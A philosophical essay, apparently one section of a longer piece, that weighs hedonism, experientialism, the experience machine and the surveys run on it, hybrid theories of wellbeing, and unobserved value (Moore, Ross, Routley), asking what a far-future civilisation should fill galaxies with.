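Willem van der Deijl has defended the requirement by asking which things can have wellbeing. A stone can't be well or badly off, and the natural explanation is that it feels nothing. If wellbeing could change without any change in experience, it would be hard to explain why a stone couldn't have some. This is probably the best of the three arguments, but its conclusion doesn't quite follow. Only a person can be an aunt, yet somebody can become one without anything changing inside her. Similarly, friendship might require two conscious beings who care about each other, which rules out stones, and still depend on whether the other person's affection is real. If wellbeing consists of goods like that, we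 can explain why stones have none without accepting the requirement.

### Can we see that pleasure is good?

Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, agrees with most philosophers that hedonism is counterintuitive. He thinks this hardly counts against it, because moral intuitions are so unreliable. A later version, Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, can be condensed as follows:

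1. We should trust a belief only as far as the process that produced it is reliable.
2. Introspection, which means attending to what an experience is like, reliably tells us that pleasure is good.
3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable by itself.
4. Therefore pleasure is probably the only good thing.

The third premise rests largely on moral disagreement. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Many societies have thought genocide permissible, and some have thought it a duty. When people contradict each other about an objective matter, at least one of them is wrong, so whatever process produces most moral beliefs must produce many false ones. Introspection could still be reliable, because it produces only a few moral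 beliefs and is generally accurate about experience. You can notice that your experience of a lemon is bright, and Sinhababu thinks you can notice in the same way that your pleasure is good. He compares this to Galileo using a telescope that had proved reliable on earth to look at Jupiter.

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette makes a stronger claim in her doctoral thesis, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt, 2008). She argues that intrinsic goodness simply is a quality that all pleasant experiences share, and that we get the concept of goodness from feeling it. It would then be true by definition that pleasure is good. G. E. Moore had objected to all such definitions on the grounds that one can always sensibly ask whether the thing in question is really good. Hewitt replies that this question seems open because people may be asking whether a pleasure is good all things considered, given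 that it can have bad effects, and because they may confuse the pleasure with things they associate with it.

Carlsmith grants that we know directly how pleasure feels, but denies that this supports hedonism. Saying that a hot bath feels good describes an experience, while saying that the experience is good in the ethical sense means that there is reason to bring it about. Carlsmith imagines a nihilist, who believes that nothing matters, agreeing with everything the hedonist says about how pleasure feels and then asking why anybody should promote it. If goodness is something beyond the natural facts, knowing how pleasure feels does not give us knowledge of goodness. If goodness is one of the natural facts, somebody still has to show which one, and attending to a pleasure does not do that.

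Rawlette's definition would close the gap, but the argument would then depend on the definition. Carlsmith describes a man called Wendell who believes that the pleasure of his hot bath is good and also that it was wrong to put his neighbour in an experience machine against her will. Wendell can be certain how the bath feels without any reason to think that "good" means "pleasant". The definition also implies that people who call knowledge good have made the strange mistake of taking a feeling of their own for a feature of something outside the mind.

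### Does the debunking stop at pleasure?

Hedonists can explain in several ways why people would think that knowledge or friendship is good in itself even if it were not. One explanation is that these things so reliably lead to pleasure that people come to treat them as ends. Another, evolutionary explanation is that our ancestors did better if they valued friends and information for their own sake, whether or not such things have intrinsic value. Heathwood warns that arguments of this kind may discredit every belief about value.

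Natural selection would obviously favour animals that treat pain as bad, whether or not it is objectively bad, because an animal that treats a burn as something to stop will pull its paw out of the fire. Sinhababu replies that natural selection made introspection accurate, because a creature that misread its own experiences would misread its surroundings, and that the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of this accurate faculty. However, the selection pressure he describes favours accuracy about what experiences are like. This explains why we are right that a burn hurts, but it supports the belief that the burn is bad only if badness is part of what the burn is like, which Carlsmith disputes.

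People also disagree about whether pleasure is good, though less strongly. Ascetics distrust pleasure, and many people think that a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse. Sinhababu attributes these judgements to guilt and disgust, which can overwhelm what we learn from introspection. He may be right, since hardly anyone in severe pain doubts that it is bad. That makes pleasure and pain stronger candidates for intrinsic value than the others, but the doubts that the argument raises about the others still apply to them.

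The conclusion has a further problem. Sinhababu's earlier paper said that we should doubt goods other than pleasure rather than deny that they exist, but the later one concludes that pleasure is probably the only good. If introspection is our only way to detect value, and it can detect nothing outside experience, then its failure to detect the value of knowledge is no evidence that knowledge lacks value. Someone planning how to use a galaxy would have reason to leave open the possibility that knowledge has value.

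Rawlette has doubts about her own view. In *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, an interview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, she responds to a listener's case in which someone kidnapped your spouse long ago and left a perfect robot in their place. Your real spouse lives elsewhere with a robot copy of you, and both of you are as happy as before. Rawlette would choose to have the real spouse, but she suspects that this is only a preference, since the situation is not bad for anybody. Yet she says the best objection to her view is that truly caring for another person seems to have a value beyond the pleasure it brings. Given her theory, she thinks this intuition is probably mistaken, but she allows that a more intelligent being might see why it was right.

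### The appeal of a single good

If these arguments don't settle the matter, hedonism's simplicity might count in its favour. Heathwood makes a version of this argument using a typical pluralist list: accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations.

1. There should be some explanation of why these five things are good and others, such as self-respect, are not.
2. An explanation would identify one feature that makes each of them good.
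3. But then that feature would be the only basic good, and the theory would be monist after all.
4. Therefore pluralists must either leave their list unexplained or give up pluralism.

Pluralists can in turn ask hedonists why only pleasure is good. If the answer is that pleasure just is good, then hedonists have one unexplained fact where pluralists have five. That is an advantage, but a small one if the longer list fits our considered judgements much better. Hedonists might instead say that we can feel the goodness of pleasure directly, but then the simplicity argument depends on the argument from introspection and is no stronger than it.

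Simplicity also supports every form of monism equally, since "only knowledge is good" is as simple as "only pleasure is good". The most obvious feature shared by the five items on the list may be that people want them, and getting what you want is not an experience. Experientialists who believe in several goods have to explain why those things are good, just as other pluralists do. Being conscious states can't be the explanation, because agony is a conscious state too.

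In Sidgwick's practical version, people need a common standard to decide how far to pursue truth or beauty when the pursuit causes pain. Happiness was the only systematic standard he could find that seemed to deserve serious consideration, and this finally led him to hedonism. But needing a common standard does not show that one exists, let alone that it is happiness.

### More than pleasantness

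Some experientialists, including Uriah Kriegel, therefore accept Sidgwick's claim about consciousness without concluding, as he did, that pleasure is the only ultimate good. Van der Deijl argues that the most plausible form of experientialism is pluralist. An essay on the EA Forum, *Experientialist theories of well-being*, lists novelty, fulfilment and aesthetic experience as things that might make an experience valuable.

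Suppose two long dreams are equally pleasant at every moment. One is a steady warm glow. In the other, the dreamer falls in love, seems to grasp a beautiful proof and stands in awe beneath a dreamed waterfall. Neither dream involves real knowledge or friendship, so these can't be reasons to prefer the second. If the second is still better, something besides pleasantness makes an experience good.

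A hedonist may suspect that people who prefer the second dream are imagining it as more pleasant, despite the instructions. Sidgwick's subtraction is a more serious objection. He thought that if you take away the pleasure of grasping a proof, and the experience's relation to a real proof, nothing of value is left. He could have said much the same about awe at a waterfall that isn't there.

The pluralist can reply that you can't find the value of an experience by valuing its parts separately. Moore believed in what he called organic wholes, whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Joy and the sense of having understood something might be worth more together than joy alone, even if the sense of understanding is worth nothing by itself. This is coherent but difficult to test, because anyone comparing two experiences is also comparing how pleasant they are.

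Part of the dispute is about the word "pleasure". Sidgwick used it for any feeling we want to keep or reproduce, so awe counts as a pleasure if people want it to continue. Sinhababu means a single quality, feeling good, that runs through every pleasant experience as brightness runs through the sight of a lemon and of a sunny sky. He allows that pleasures might instead feel good in fundamentally different ways, in which case, he says, introspection would support a pluralist hedonism with several kinds of goodness. Someone building hedonium on Sinhababu's main view would look for the most efficient way to produce that one quality. If there were several kinds of goodness, they would first have to find out how many.

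Pluralism about experience could still lead to a uniform universe. If value is separable, and awe produces more value per unit of resources than tenderness, the best plan would be to fill the galaxies with awe. If experiences are worth more in combination, the best unit would be a richer state of mind, perhaps a whole dream of love and discovery. This would presumably take more resources to run than simple bliss, but the result could still be a trillion copies of the same dream. These experientialists would see nothing wrong with the robot spouse, as long as the love felt the same.

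Unlike hedonists, some experientialists think that suffering is bad in itself but that pleasure is not good in itself. They think pleasure has value only when it relieves or prevents suffering, and that no amount of it can make up for suffering elsewhere. Rachels thinks severe pain gives the person feeling it evidence that it is bad, and he concludes partly by analogy that pleasure is good. Someone who accepts the evidence but rejects the analogy will care only about suffering. For them, hedonium is no better than an empty galaxy, where nobody exists to be deprived of pleasure. Their main reason to send ships to other stars would be to prevent or relieve suffering there, and they would have to weigh that against the chance that settlement would create more of it. The usual objection is that this view makes a universe full of joy worse than an empty one if it contains a single headache. Some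 defenders accept this, while others say that only extreme suffering counts.

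## Do knowledge and achievement matter beyond how they feel?

You can reject experientialism without believing in goods that no mind ever encounters. Knowledge and achievement both need a mind, but they also depend on the facts. An astronomer with a false theory lacks knowledge however sure they feel, and someone who dreams of climbing a mountain has not climbed it.

Hurka's *Value Theory* describes knowledge and achievement as matches between a mind and the world. A person has knowledge when their mind matches the world, and achieves something when the world comes to match their goal. Suppose two engineers each launch a probe towards another star and die believing that it arrived. One probe did arrive, but the other exploded just after its last signal. The engineers' lives felt the same, but only one of them achieved the goal. If that difference matters, the best future depends on more than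 what goes on inside minds.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of whether knowledge and achievement matter beyond how they feel. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recommends his 1989 version, in which you plug in for life instead of two years at a time and forget that you did. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy maintain the machines, and everyone else can have one too, so nobody needs you to stay behind. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

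Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, separate the factual claims on which the argument rests. With the moral the encyclopedia draws, it goes like this:

1. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their duties to others, would rather live in reality than in the machine.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality really is good for people in itself.
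4. Therefore wellbeing does not consist only of experiences.

If the argument works, it counts against every experientialist theory of wellbeing, not just hedonism, because the machine can supply awe and the feeling of understanding as easily as pleasure. But it doesn't prove these theories false. Most people value wealth, but that doesn't mean people who don't are mistaken. The machine also takes away several things at once, including knowledge, achievement and the company of real people, so refusing to use it doesn't show which of them mattered. And the argument is about what is good *for* someone. Welfarists can apply its conclusion directly to the value of a universe, but a hedonist about wellbeing could still think that knowledge makes the universe better without benefiting anybody.

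Refusing also shows that someone values reality a good deal, since they are giving up pleasure for it. But someone who accepts may value reality too, and just value the extra pleasure more. People make real choices of this kind, as Freud did when he refused painkillers at the end of his life to keep his mind clear. Hurka thinks such preferences are quite common.

### What people choose

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the choice to first-year philosophy and marketing students, each of whom read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that contradicted the scenario's assumptions, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction.

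The objection that has done most damage to Nozick's argument is that people may simply prefer the life they already have. Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that one could test this by reversing the question, and Felipe De Brigard did so in a study published in 2010. His participants, undergraduates with no background in philosophy, had to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in a machine. Would they like to be unplugged? The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for three versions:

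- When De Brigard said nothing about their real life, 54 percent chose to return to it.
- When their real life was in a maximum security prison, 13 percent did.
- When they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 percent did.

If people refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave if they learn they are already inside. Many people asked to imagine this did not want to leave. De Brigard concluded that people value their status quo, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) repeats this argument and adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. Second Life is a poor comparison, though, because the other people in it are real.

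The 2010 results are weaker than their reputation. Each version had only 24 students (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*), so the first and third results differ by a single person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 percent, but wanting to stay out of prison is little evidence of indifference to reality. Reversing the question also doesn't remove the bias toward the familiar, because the familiar life is now the one in the machine. And about half the students who were told nothing about their real life were willing to give up everyone and everything they had ever known for it, which suggests that they valued reality itself.

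Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and must now settle in one or the other. Life in the machine would be much more enjoyable. About 55 percent of the students thought Boris should choose it, compared with 16 percent who would have plugged into Nozick's machine. Weijers found that tidying up the scenario raised the figure by 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added another 12, and splitting Boris's past evenly added 12 more.

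So a large part of the reluctance Nozick relied on probably had little to do with the value of reality. The rest is still some evidence. Nearly half wanted Boris to give up a great deal of pleasure for a real life, and the majority who didn't may have thought reality was good for him but not good enough to make up for the lost pleasure.

Later surveys suggest that people value reality in large part because of the other people in it. Weijers asked 140 Americans online about an experience machine that they would enter alone, and 42 percent said they should accept it. When he told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, 68 percent accepted. Experientialists can say that reality without your family is lonely and therefore less pleasant. But both machines offered enhanced imitations of family and friends, and a pluralist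 who counts real relationships as a good would expect far more people to accept the imitations once the real people were out of reach.

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of participants who accepted rose from 29 to 53 percent. The pill changes how you feel but leaves you in the same world with the same people, so the result fits Nozick's diagnosis rather well, although a pill is also less strange than a tank, which may explain some of the rise.

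The survey closest to the choice about galaxies was conducted at a Chinese university by K. Inglis and published in 2021. Inglis described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant heroin-like bliss, without virtual reality, and asked whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3 percent said yes. According to the encyclopedia, respondents may have pictured the bliss as boring or disgusting, which is also what defenders of hedonium say about its critics.

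### Two lives that feel the same

In 2016, Eden Lin proposed a version of the experience machine test that avoids both status quo bias and the lure of extra pleasure. Lin compares two lives with identical experiences, one lived in reality and one in a machine, rather than asking whether you would plug in. Any experientialist must say that the two lives are equally good for the people living them. If the real life is better for the person living it, something besides experience matters.

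Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people recruited online a version of Weijers's story about Boris, changed so that he would be equally happy in the machine or in real life. Seventy-three, or 90 percent, said he should choose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or assumed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

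Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. This was a mistake, though perhaps not the disastrous one the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it. Respondents had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference, while most said that reality mattered in itself. A more interesting objection is that people in this example give up no pleasure by choosing the real life. Somebody who is 99 percent sure of hedonism should still choose it, because it might be better. Their choice therefore shows only that they are not completely certain of hedonism.

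Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that the real life also does more for others. A real novelist leaves behind a novel, so we may be admiring the life morally when we think we are judging how well it goes for the novelist. To avoid this problem, one could compare two hermits who each spend years on a theorem and never tell anyone. One proof is correct, and the other contains an error that its author never finds. Many people will still think life went better for the hermit with the correct proof, but probably not by much.

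Lin's comparison is good evidence that experience isn't everything, but its main limitation is that it can't show how much the rest is worth. A civilisation choosing between hedonium and scientists needs to know this, because choosing the scientists means giving up a great deal of pleasure.

Professional philosophers are mostly against both the machine and experientialism. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, 77 percent of the 1,642 who answered said they would not enter the machine and 13 percent said they would. Of the 967 who answered the question on wellbeing, 53 percent accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory, 19 percent desire satisfaction, and 13 percent hedonism or experientialism. A quarter gave some other answer, and respondents could endorse more than one. Bourget and Chalmers, who organised the survey, say in *Editors' thoughts* that they left the details of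 the machine to the reader and perhaps should have asked whether entering is rational. A philosopher might think the machine would be best for them but refuse to enter because of their children.

These majorities deserve some weight, but less than expert opinion usually gets. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the experience machine. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers had misread or resisted the terms of the example, compared with 39 percent of the laypeople.

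### Which truths, and which feats?

Even if knowledge and achievement matter in themselves, few people think that every instance matters equally. Learning the exact number of pebbles on a beach would give you new knowledge, but it would be strange to use a galaxy's resources to learn facts like that.

Hurka reports that many writers give the highest value to knowledge that is general and explanatory. A physical law covers many objects across all of space and time, and someone who understands it can use it to explain many particular facts, whereas a count of pebbles explains almost nothing. The facts a law explains sit below it in a hierarchy, and the more of them there are, the more valuable it is to know the law.

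Achievements have a similar structure, with means taking the place of explained facts. The most valuable goals extend over long periods and many people, and reaching them requires reaching many smaller goals first. Founding a just state would rank high on this measure, as would carrying out a plan for one's whole life or doing a particular activity that is complex and challenging.

Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes some result. The competence condition rules out luck. A chemist who creates a miracle drug by knocking over a flask has not achieved it, even after a hard day's work, because the chemist didn't understand how the spill would lead to the drug. Difficulty is a matter of effort and is relative to the person, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement after a stroke. Bradford argues that effort is valuable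 because it exercises the will, one of our characteristic capacities, so even a difficult feat with a worthless result has some value.

These two accounts have different implications for designing minds from scratch. If effort is what counts, a designer could build very simple minds that strain at the limit of their powers to stack three blocks. Such minds might need few resources, and a civilisation that wanted as much achievement as possible might fill galaxies with them. The result would resemble hedonium, with strain in place of bliss. Bradford can reply that exercising reason matters as well as exercising the will, and the block-stackers have little capacity to reason. Hurka's measure excludes them more directly, since stacking three blocks involves hardly any smaller goals. His measure favours enormous joint projects, such as steering a star or writing the history of a whole galaxy,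 although each participant's share may be tiny.

Knowledge raises a different problem because the most valuable knowledge takes up very little room. A complete fundamental physics might fit in one ship's library. If what matters is that a civilisation has this understanding, the first settled planet would already have most of it, and the remaining billions of galaxies would mainly add facts about local geography. If each person's understanding counts separately, a trillion physicists are worth a trillion times as much as one, and the value of knowledge keeps growing with resources, just as the value of pleasure does. The most efficient way to produce that value might then be to make a trillion copies of the smallest mind that can understand the theory. The experience machine debate doesn't help to choose between these two ways of counting.

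Knowledge, achievement and love do not require a biological body. A simulated mathematician who proves a theorem has really proved it, and two simulated people who love each other are not deceived about each other. Nozick's experience machine is objectionable because its users have false beliefs and are alone, and a civilisation running on computers could avoid both.

### After everything has been solved

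A civilisation that shares its results can make each discovery only once, but every new person can come to understand what was discovered, such as how gravity works. So a civilisation never uses up the value of knowledge if that value lies in understanding, but if it lies in being first, each discovery leaves one fewer for everyone else to make.

Distance partly solves this problem, because the expansion of space will eventually cut remote settlements off from one another, and each could then make its own discoveries. But settlers who wanted their descendants to have the achievement of working out physics would have to withhold what was already known, perhaps for centuries, along with any medicine that depended on it. Someone who values both knowledge and achievement must weigh one against the other here, and the case for withholding a cure so that someone else can discover it is very weak.

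Mathematics, at least, will never be finished. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. But most of the infinitely many truths that remain may be as trivial as the pebble count. Gödel's theorem doesn't settle whether mathematicians will keep finding deep and general ones, which is what matters by Hurka's standard.

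Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about life in a "solved world", where machines do everything better than people can. Almost nothing would require human effort, not just paid work. A drug could make people fit without exercise, and technology could also remove the need for effort in study, shopping and much of parenthood. Bostrom suggests that people could still adopt goals that specify the means as well as the end. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club herself, and no machine can do that for her.

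The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and thought that people in utopia would spend their time playing games. On Bradford's account, overcoming such obstacles is a genuine achievement. A chess player who wins after a hard struggle has really won, while someone in Nozick's tank has only the experience of winning. A life of games lacks achievements whose results matter for other reasons, like ending a famine. That is a loss if the importance of the result adds to the value of the feat. But hardly anyone would start a famine so that somebody could end it, which suggests that we value these achievements mainly because the famine is already there.

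Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, took up the same problem in a series of essays from 2008 and 2009 on what he called fun theory, the study of how much there is to enjoy and whether it could run out. He discussed a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a digital man who rewires himself to be passionately absorbed in carving table legs and makes them by the thousand. The man is busy, skilled and happy, but Yudkowsky objected that he eventually learns nothing new from making another leg. On this view, a worthwhile challenge must require some insight the person doesn't already have.

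That is a harder test than Bradford's, since the ten-thousandth table leg might still take effort. It also makes running out of challenges a more serious threat, because a cleverer mind gets more out of each challenge but uses it up sooner and then needs a bigger one. Yudkowsky argued that the range of possible challenges grows much faster than the minds that explore it, so people who increase their intelligence gradually need not run out. This may be right, but it is a conjecture about how many deep ideas there are. Bostrom is less troubled, partly because most people already make their most important discoveries early in life. Infants learn that objects persist and that other people have minds, and few adults discover anything as important again.

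### When goods count only if someone enjoys them

A galaxy full of scientists who know everything and feel nothing seems nearly as bleak as one full of hedonium. Protarchus rejected both kinds of life in the *Philebus*, and several philosophers have since tried to explain what is wrong with them by combining knowledge and pleasure into a single good. Derek Parfit suggested that knowledge without any pleasure in it may have no value, and that pleasure in the wrong things may have none either. On his suggestion, the good is having knowledge, love or beauty while strongly wanting it. Susan Wolf similarly thinks that meaning arises when people are actively engaged in projects of real worth.

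Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, distinguishes radical hybrid theories, on which neither part has any value alone, from moderate ones, on which each has some and the combination has more. Shelly Kagan has explored a lopsided version, on which unenjoyed knowledge does nothing for your wellbeing and enjoying worthless things does at most a little.

On any of these views, the pleasure has to be taken *in* the good thing. If you read a great poem with indifference while enjoying a piece of chocolate, you have both pleasure and poetry, but not the combination Parfit had in mind. This requirement makes a large difference to how a galaxy should be used. Suppose its resources could produce 100 units of pleasure in blissful devices, 100 units of knowledge in joyless researchers, or 40 units of each in researchers who delight in what they know. In this example, the radical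 theory counts a unit only when the same individual has both pleasure and knowledge, so only the third option has any value.

| Use of the galaxy | Hedonism | Pluralism that adds the goods up | Radical hybrid theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blissful devices | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Joyless researchers | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Half of each | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Delighted researchers | 40 | 80 | 80 |

A pluralist who adds the goods up has no objection to specialised minds, some blissful and others learned. Only the hybrid theorist insists that the same mind must have both. If adding delight to a researcher took few resources, so that the last row rose to 90 of each, the pluralist would build delighted researchers too, and the two theories would agree.

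Hurka doubts that hybrid theories combine a subjective good with an objective one. Pleasure in poetry contributes something that pleasure in chocolate doesn't, so what matters must be whether the pleasure suits its object, which is an objective matter, and not how pleasant it is. A compassionate person's pain at someone else's suffering is fitting in the same way, although it isn't pleasant. Hurka therefore suspects that a longer list of goods would work equally well, with knowledge, pleasure, and the love of knowledge as separate items. On that list the joyless researchers still have some value, which fits the way people admire a great discovery without asking whether its author was happy.

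A designer could make minds that are ecstatic about counting blades of grass, and they would get everything they wanted. Hybrid theorists give this little or no credit because ecstasy isn't a fitting response to counting grass. Fanciullo (2020) reaches a similar result with "objective hedonism". On this view, only enjoyment makes a life go well, but how much it does so depends partly on the worth of what you enjoy. Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, instead holds that something can be good for you either because you care about it in the right way or because it has value of its own. On that theory, many more futures contain some good, possibly including the one with the grass-counters.

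The radical theory does not easily explain why suffering is bad. A sudden agonising pain in the back is bad whatever else is going on. But if pleasure counts only when it accompanies something worthwhile, one might expect pain to count only when it accompanies something objectively bad, such as false belief or failure. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, concludes that hybrid theories give an implausible account of what makes a life go badly. Their defenders could treat pain separately and say that it is always bad, but this would make the theory less tidy. The radical version also implies that a dog's delight in a run on the beach is worth nothing unless running counts as a worthwhile activity, and most people would reject the theory before accepting that.

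The moderate version avoids this and still favours a universe of people who enjoy what they know and do. Under it, a civilisation that has solved everything can still do fairly well. Its members can't be the first to find out why stars shine, but each of them can come to understand it and be delighted. The delight would have to come from the understanding, because Kagan requires the pleasure to be properly connected to the good. Wiring minds to feel a burst of joy whenever they recited a theorem would not meet that condition.

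## Can something have value if nobody experiences it?

The astronomers and novelists have experiences, even if the value of their work doesn't lie wholly in those experiences. Some philosophers go further and think that a thing can be good when nobody experiences anything. Examples might include a mountain range on a planet that no one ever visits, or a civilisation of machines that do science and keep their promises without feeling anything. An argument that settles one of these cases may not settle the other, because an unconscious machine might have knowledge and goals, which a mountain lacks.

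### Moore's two worlds

In *Hedonism*, Moore disputed Sidgwick's claim about beauty that no one could ever contemplate. He asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, simply a heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy or hate either of them. Moore still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. He added that if we could do nothing more valuable, it would be our positive duty to make the world as beautiful as possible.

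You have to picture the two worlds to compare them, and you then enjoy one picture and recoil from the other, so it is difficult to keep your own reactions out of this example. Filth is also a poor choice for a world without observers, because it is only a mixture of chemicals until somebody smells it. If Moore had described the worlds as two long lists of atom positions, and said that human beings would have liked the look of the first, the preference for it would probably be much weaker.

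Moore's comparison also leaves open whether the beautiful world is good or merely not bad. Someone could think unseen ugliness makes a world worse but unseen beauty adds nothing. They would agree with Moore that the beautiful world is better than the ugly one, but see no reason to prefer it to empty space.

Moore himself never gave unseen beauty much weight. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, he wrote that the mere existence of beautiful things has negligible value compared with the enjoyment of them. He cared far more about whether the beauty people enjoy is real. Seventy-one years before Nozick published his experience machine, Moore imagined someone who spends eternity contemplating splendid scenery and talking to admirable people, when neither the scenery nor the people exist. He judged that universe greatly inferior to one in which both were real. For scenery, he thought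 that enjoying the real thing, and rightly believing it to be real, added much more value than the scenery has by itself.

Nine years later Moore gave up even the small value he had allowed to things nobody experiences. In *Intrinsic Value*, the final chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), it seemed to him that an intrinsic good must contain "both some feeling and also some other form of consciousness". In 1942 he said more firmly that no state of affairs can be good unless its existence entails that somebody is having an experience (quoted in Lamb 2018, *The Last Man*).

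This does not necessarily make Moore an experientialist, because a good thing that must contain an experience can also contain other things. On his theory of organic wholes, something worthless by itself can still make a whole better, because the relation between the parts can matter. Suppose an unseen waterfall is worth nothing and a hallucination of a waterfall is worth 5 units of value. Seeing a real waterfall, and knowing it is real, might be worth 8. Removing either the waterfall or the viewer would remove the extra 3 units. A civilisation that accepted these figures would provide real waterfalls wherever people would look at them, but would have no reason to carve one on a planet that nobody would visit.

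W. D. Ross also compared pairs of worlds, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), but his worlds had people in them. In one pair, both worlds contain the same amount of pleasure, but everybody in the first is virtuous and everybody in the second is vicious. In another, pleasure and virtue are equal, but the inhabitants of one world understand the laws of nature far better. Ross thought the virtuous world and the more knowledgeable world were obviously better. But he also wrote that if you imagine a universe without mind, you will "fail to find anything in it you can call good in itself" (quoted in Kahane 2013, *Our Cosmic Insignificance*).

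Ross's comparisons are easier to trust than Moore's because they don't require imagining a scene that nobody sees. They support the claim that some goods aren't wholly experiences, but not the claim that goods can exist without minds. However, Ross wrote "mind", not "consciousness". The difference could matter for machines that understood the laws of nature but felt nothing, since they might have minds without being conscious.

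### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley defended unobserved value with a new example, without mentioning Moore's. In it, the last survivor of a collapsed world destroys every animal and plant he can. We can suppose that he kills the animals painlessly, and nobody will be left to miss what he destroys. Routley thought that the man acts wrongly, and that this refutes the principle, which he found at the centre of Western ethics, that people may do what they wish as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves.

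Lamb points out that Routley's example shows little about value. The example is about an action, which might be wrong because the man is destroying things for no good reason. Routley didn't claim in 1973 that the forests had intrinsic value, although many later writers drew that conclusion.

In Routley's companion example, nobody acts out of spite. A large final generation learns that radiation has left them unable to have children. They humanely exterminate the wild animals, farm all the arable land, and replace the last forests with quarries and plantations. They may do it to satisfy reasonable needs, or to keep busy so that they worry less about dying out. Routley thought they behave badly too. Lamb suggests that if Routley was right, the wild things could have been worth more in themselves than the temporary benefit to the people who destroyed them.

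Both examples include animals that can feel. A hedonist can condemn killing whales, even painlessly, because the whales would have had more pleasure if they had lived. An example that tests for value without experience has to leave out the animals. Suppose the last person presses a button as she dies, and an hour later an explosion flattens a canyon on a lifeless moon. That seems pointless and perhaps disrespectful, but much less horrifying. Destroying a forest that has no animals falls somewhere in between, which suggests that the original reaction was partly about life and partly about creatures that have experiences.

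Routley's colleague Stanley Benn applied the argument to works of art. Benn thought that if all humans were certain to die next Christmas Day, people who care about art would feel additional regret on learning that some outstanding works would perish at the same moment. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Those who do are also thinking about paintings they already love, so their regret may express an attachment that will end when they die.

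Don Mannison, who believed that a world without valuers is a world without values, asked what Benn or Routley could say to someone who lacked the intuition. A survey could show how many people have it, but not whether they are right. The complaint is fair, but it applies to many examples in value theory, including those used against hedonism. Routley later suggested that a forest has value if somebody in some possible world would value it. This compromise counts too many things as valuable, since some possible person would value almost anything, including Moore's heap of filth.

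In another thought experiment, two old people, Alice and Bob, are alive at the end of time with a single dose of morphine. Alice is in severe pain, which the drug would ease a little. Bob is comfortable, but the drug would give him so much pleasure that total happiness would be several times greater if he took it. If Alice takes it, they will have one last conversation and die peacefully. People who would give it to Alice may think that friendship matters even when nothing will come of it. But they may equally think that relieving pain is more urgent than adding pleasure. The end-of-time setting rules out later consequences, but the example doesn't test whether something can have value if nobody experiences it, because Alice or Bob would feel all the benefits.

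### What a monument is for

Suppose the last people spend their final years carving the history of their civilisation into the surface of an airless moon, where no rain will wear it away. They die knowing that nobody will ever read it. Many people would find this moving and would be reluctant to call it a waste, but it is not obvious what could make the carved moon valuable.

If the moon's value rests on its beauty, the moon is like Moore's unseen mountains, and a natural canyon might be just as valuable.

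History looks like a more promising source of value, because the moon records what actually happened, but Matthes (2013) argues in *Engaging with the Past* that historically significant things are worth valuing because they connect people with the past. People have reason to preserve these things because they have reason to engage with them, for instance by looking at them or learning from them. He concludes that there would be no reason to preserve even the *Mona Lisa* if nobody could ever engage with it again. On this view, carving the moon might be a good way for the last people to engage with their past, but it would not matter if a comet destroyed the moon after they died.

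Historical value also fits badly with Moore's method of finding out whether a thing is good in itself by imagining it alone in the universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to hold that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, which it would have whatever else existed. Meteorites could in theory produce a moon with exactly the same marks as the carved one. If the carved moon is more valuable, its value depends partly on where the marks came from. A thing can be worth having for its own sake because of its past, but then imagining it alone won't reveal its value.

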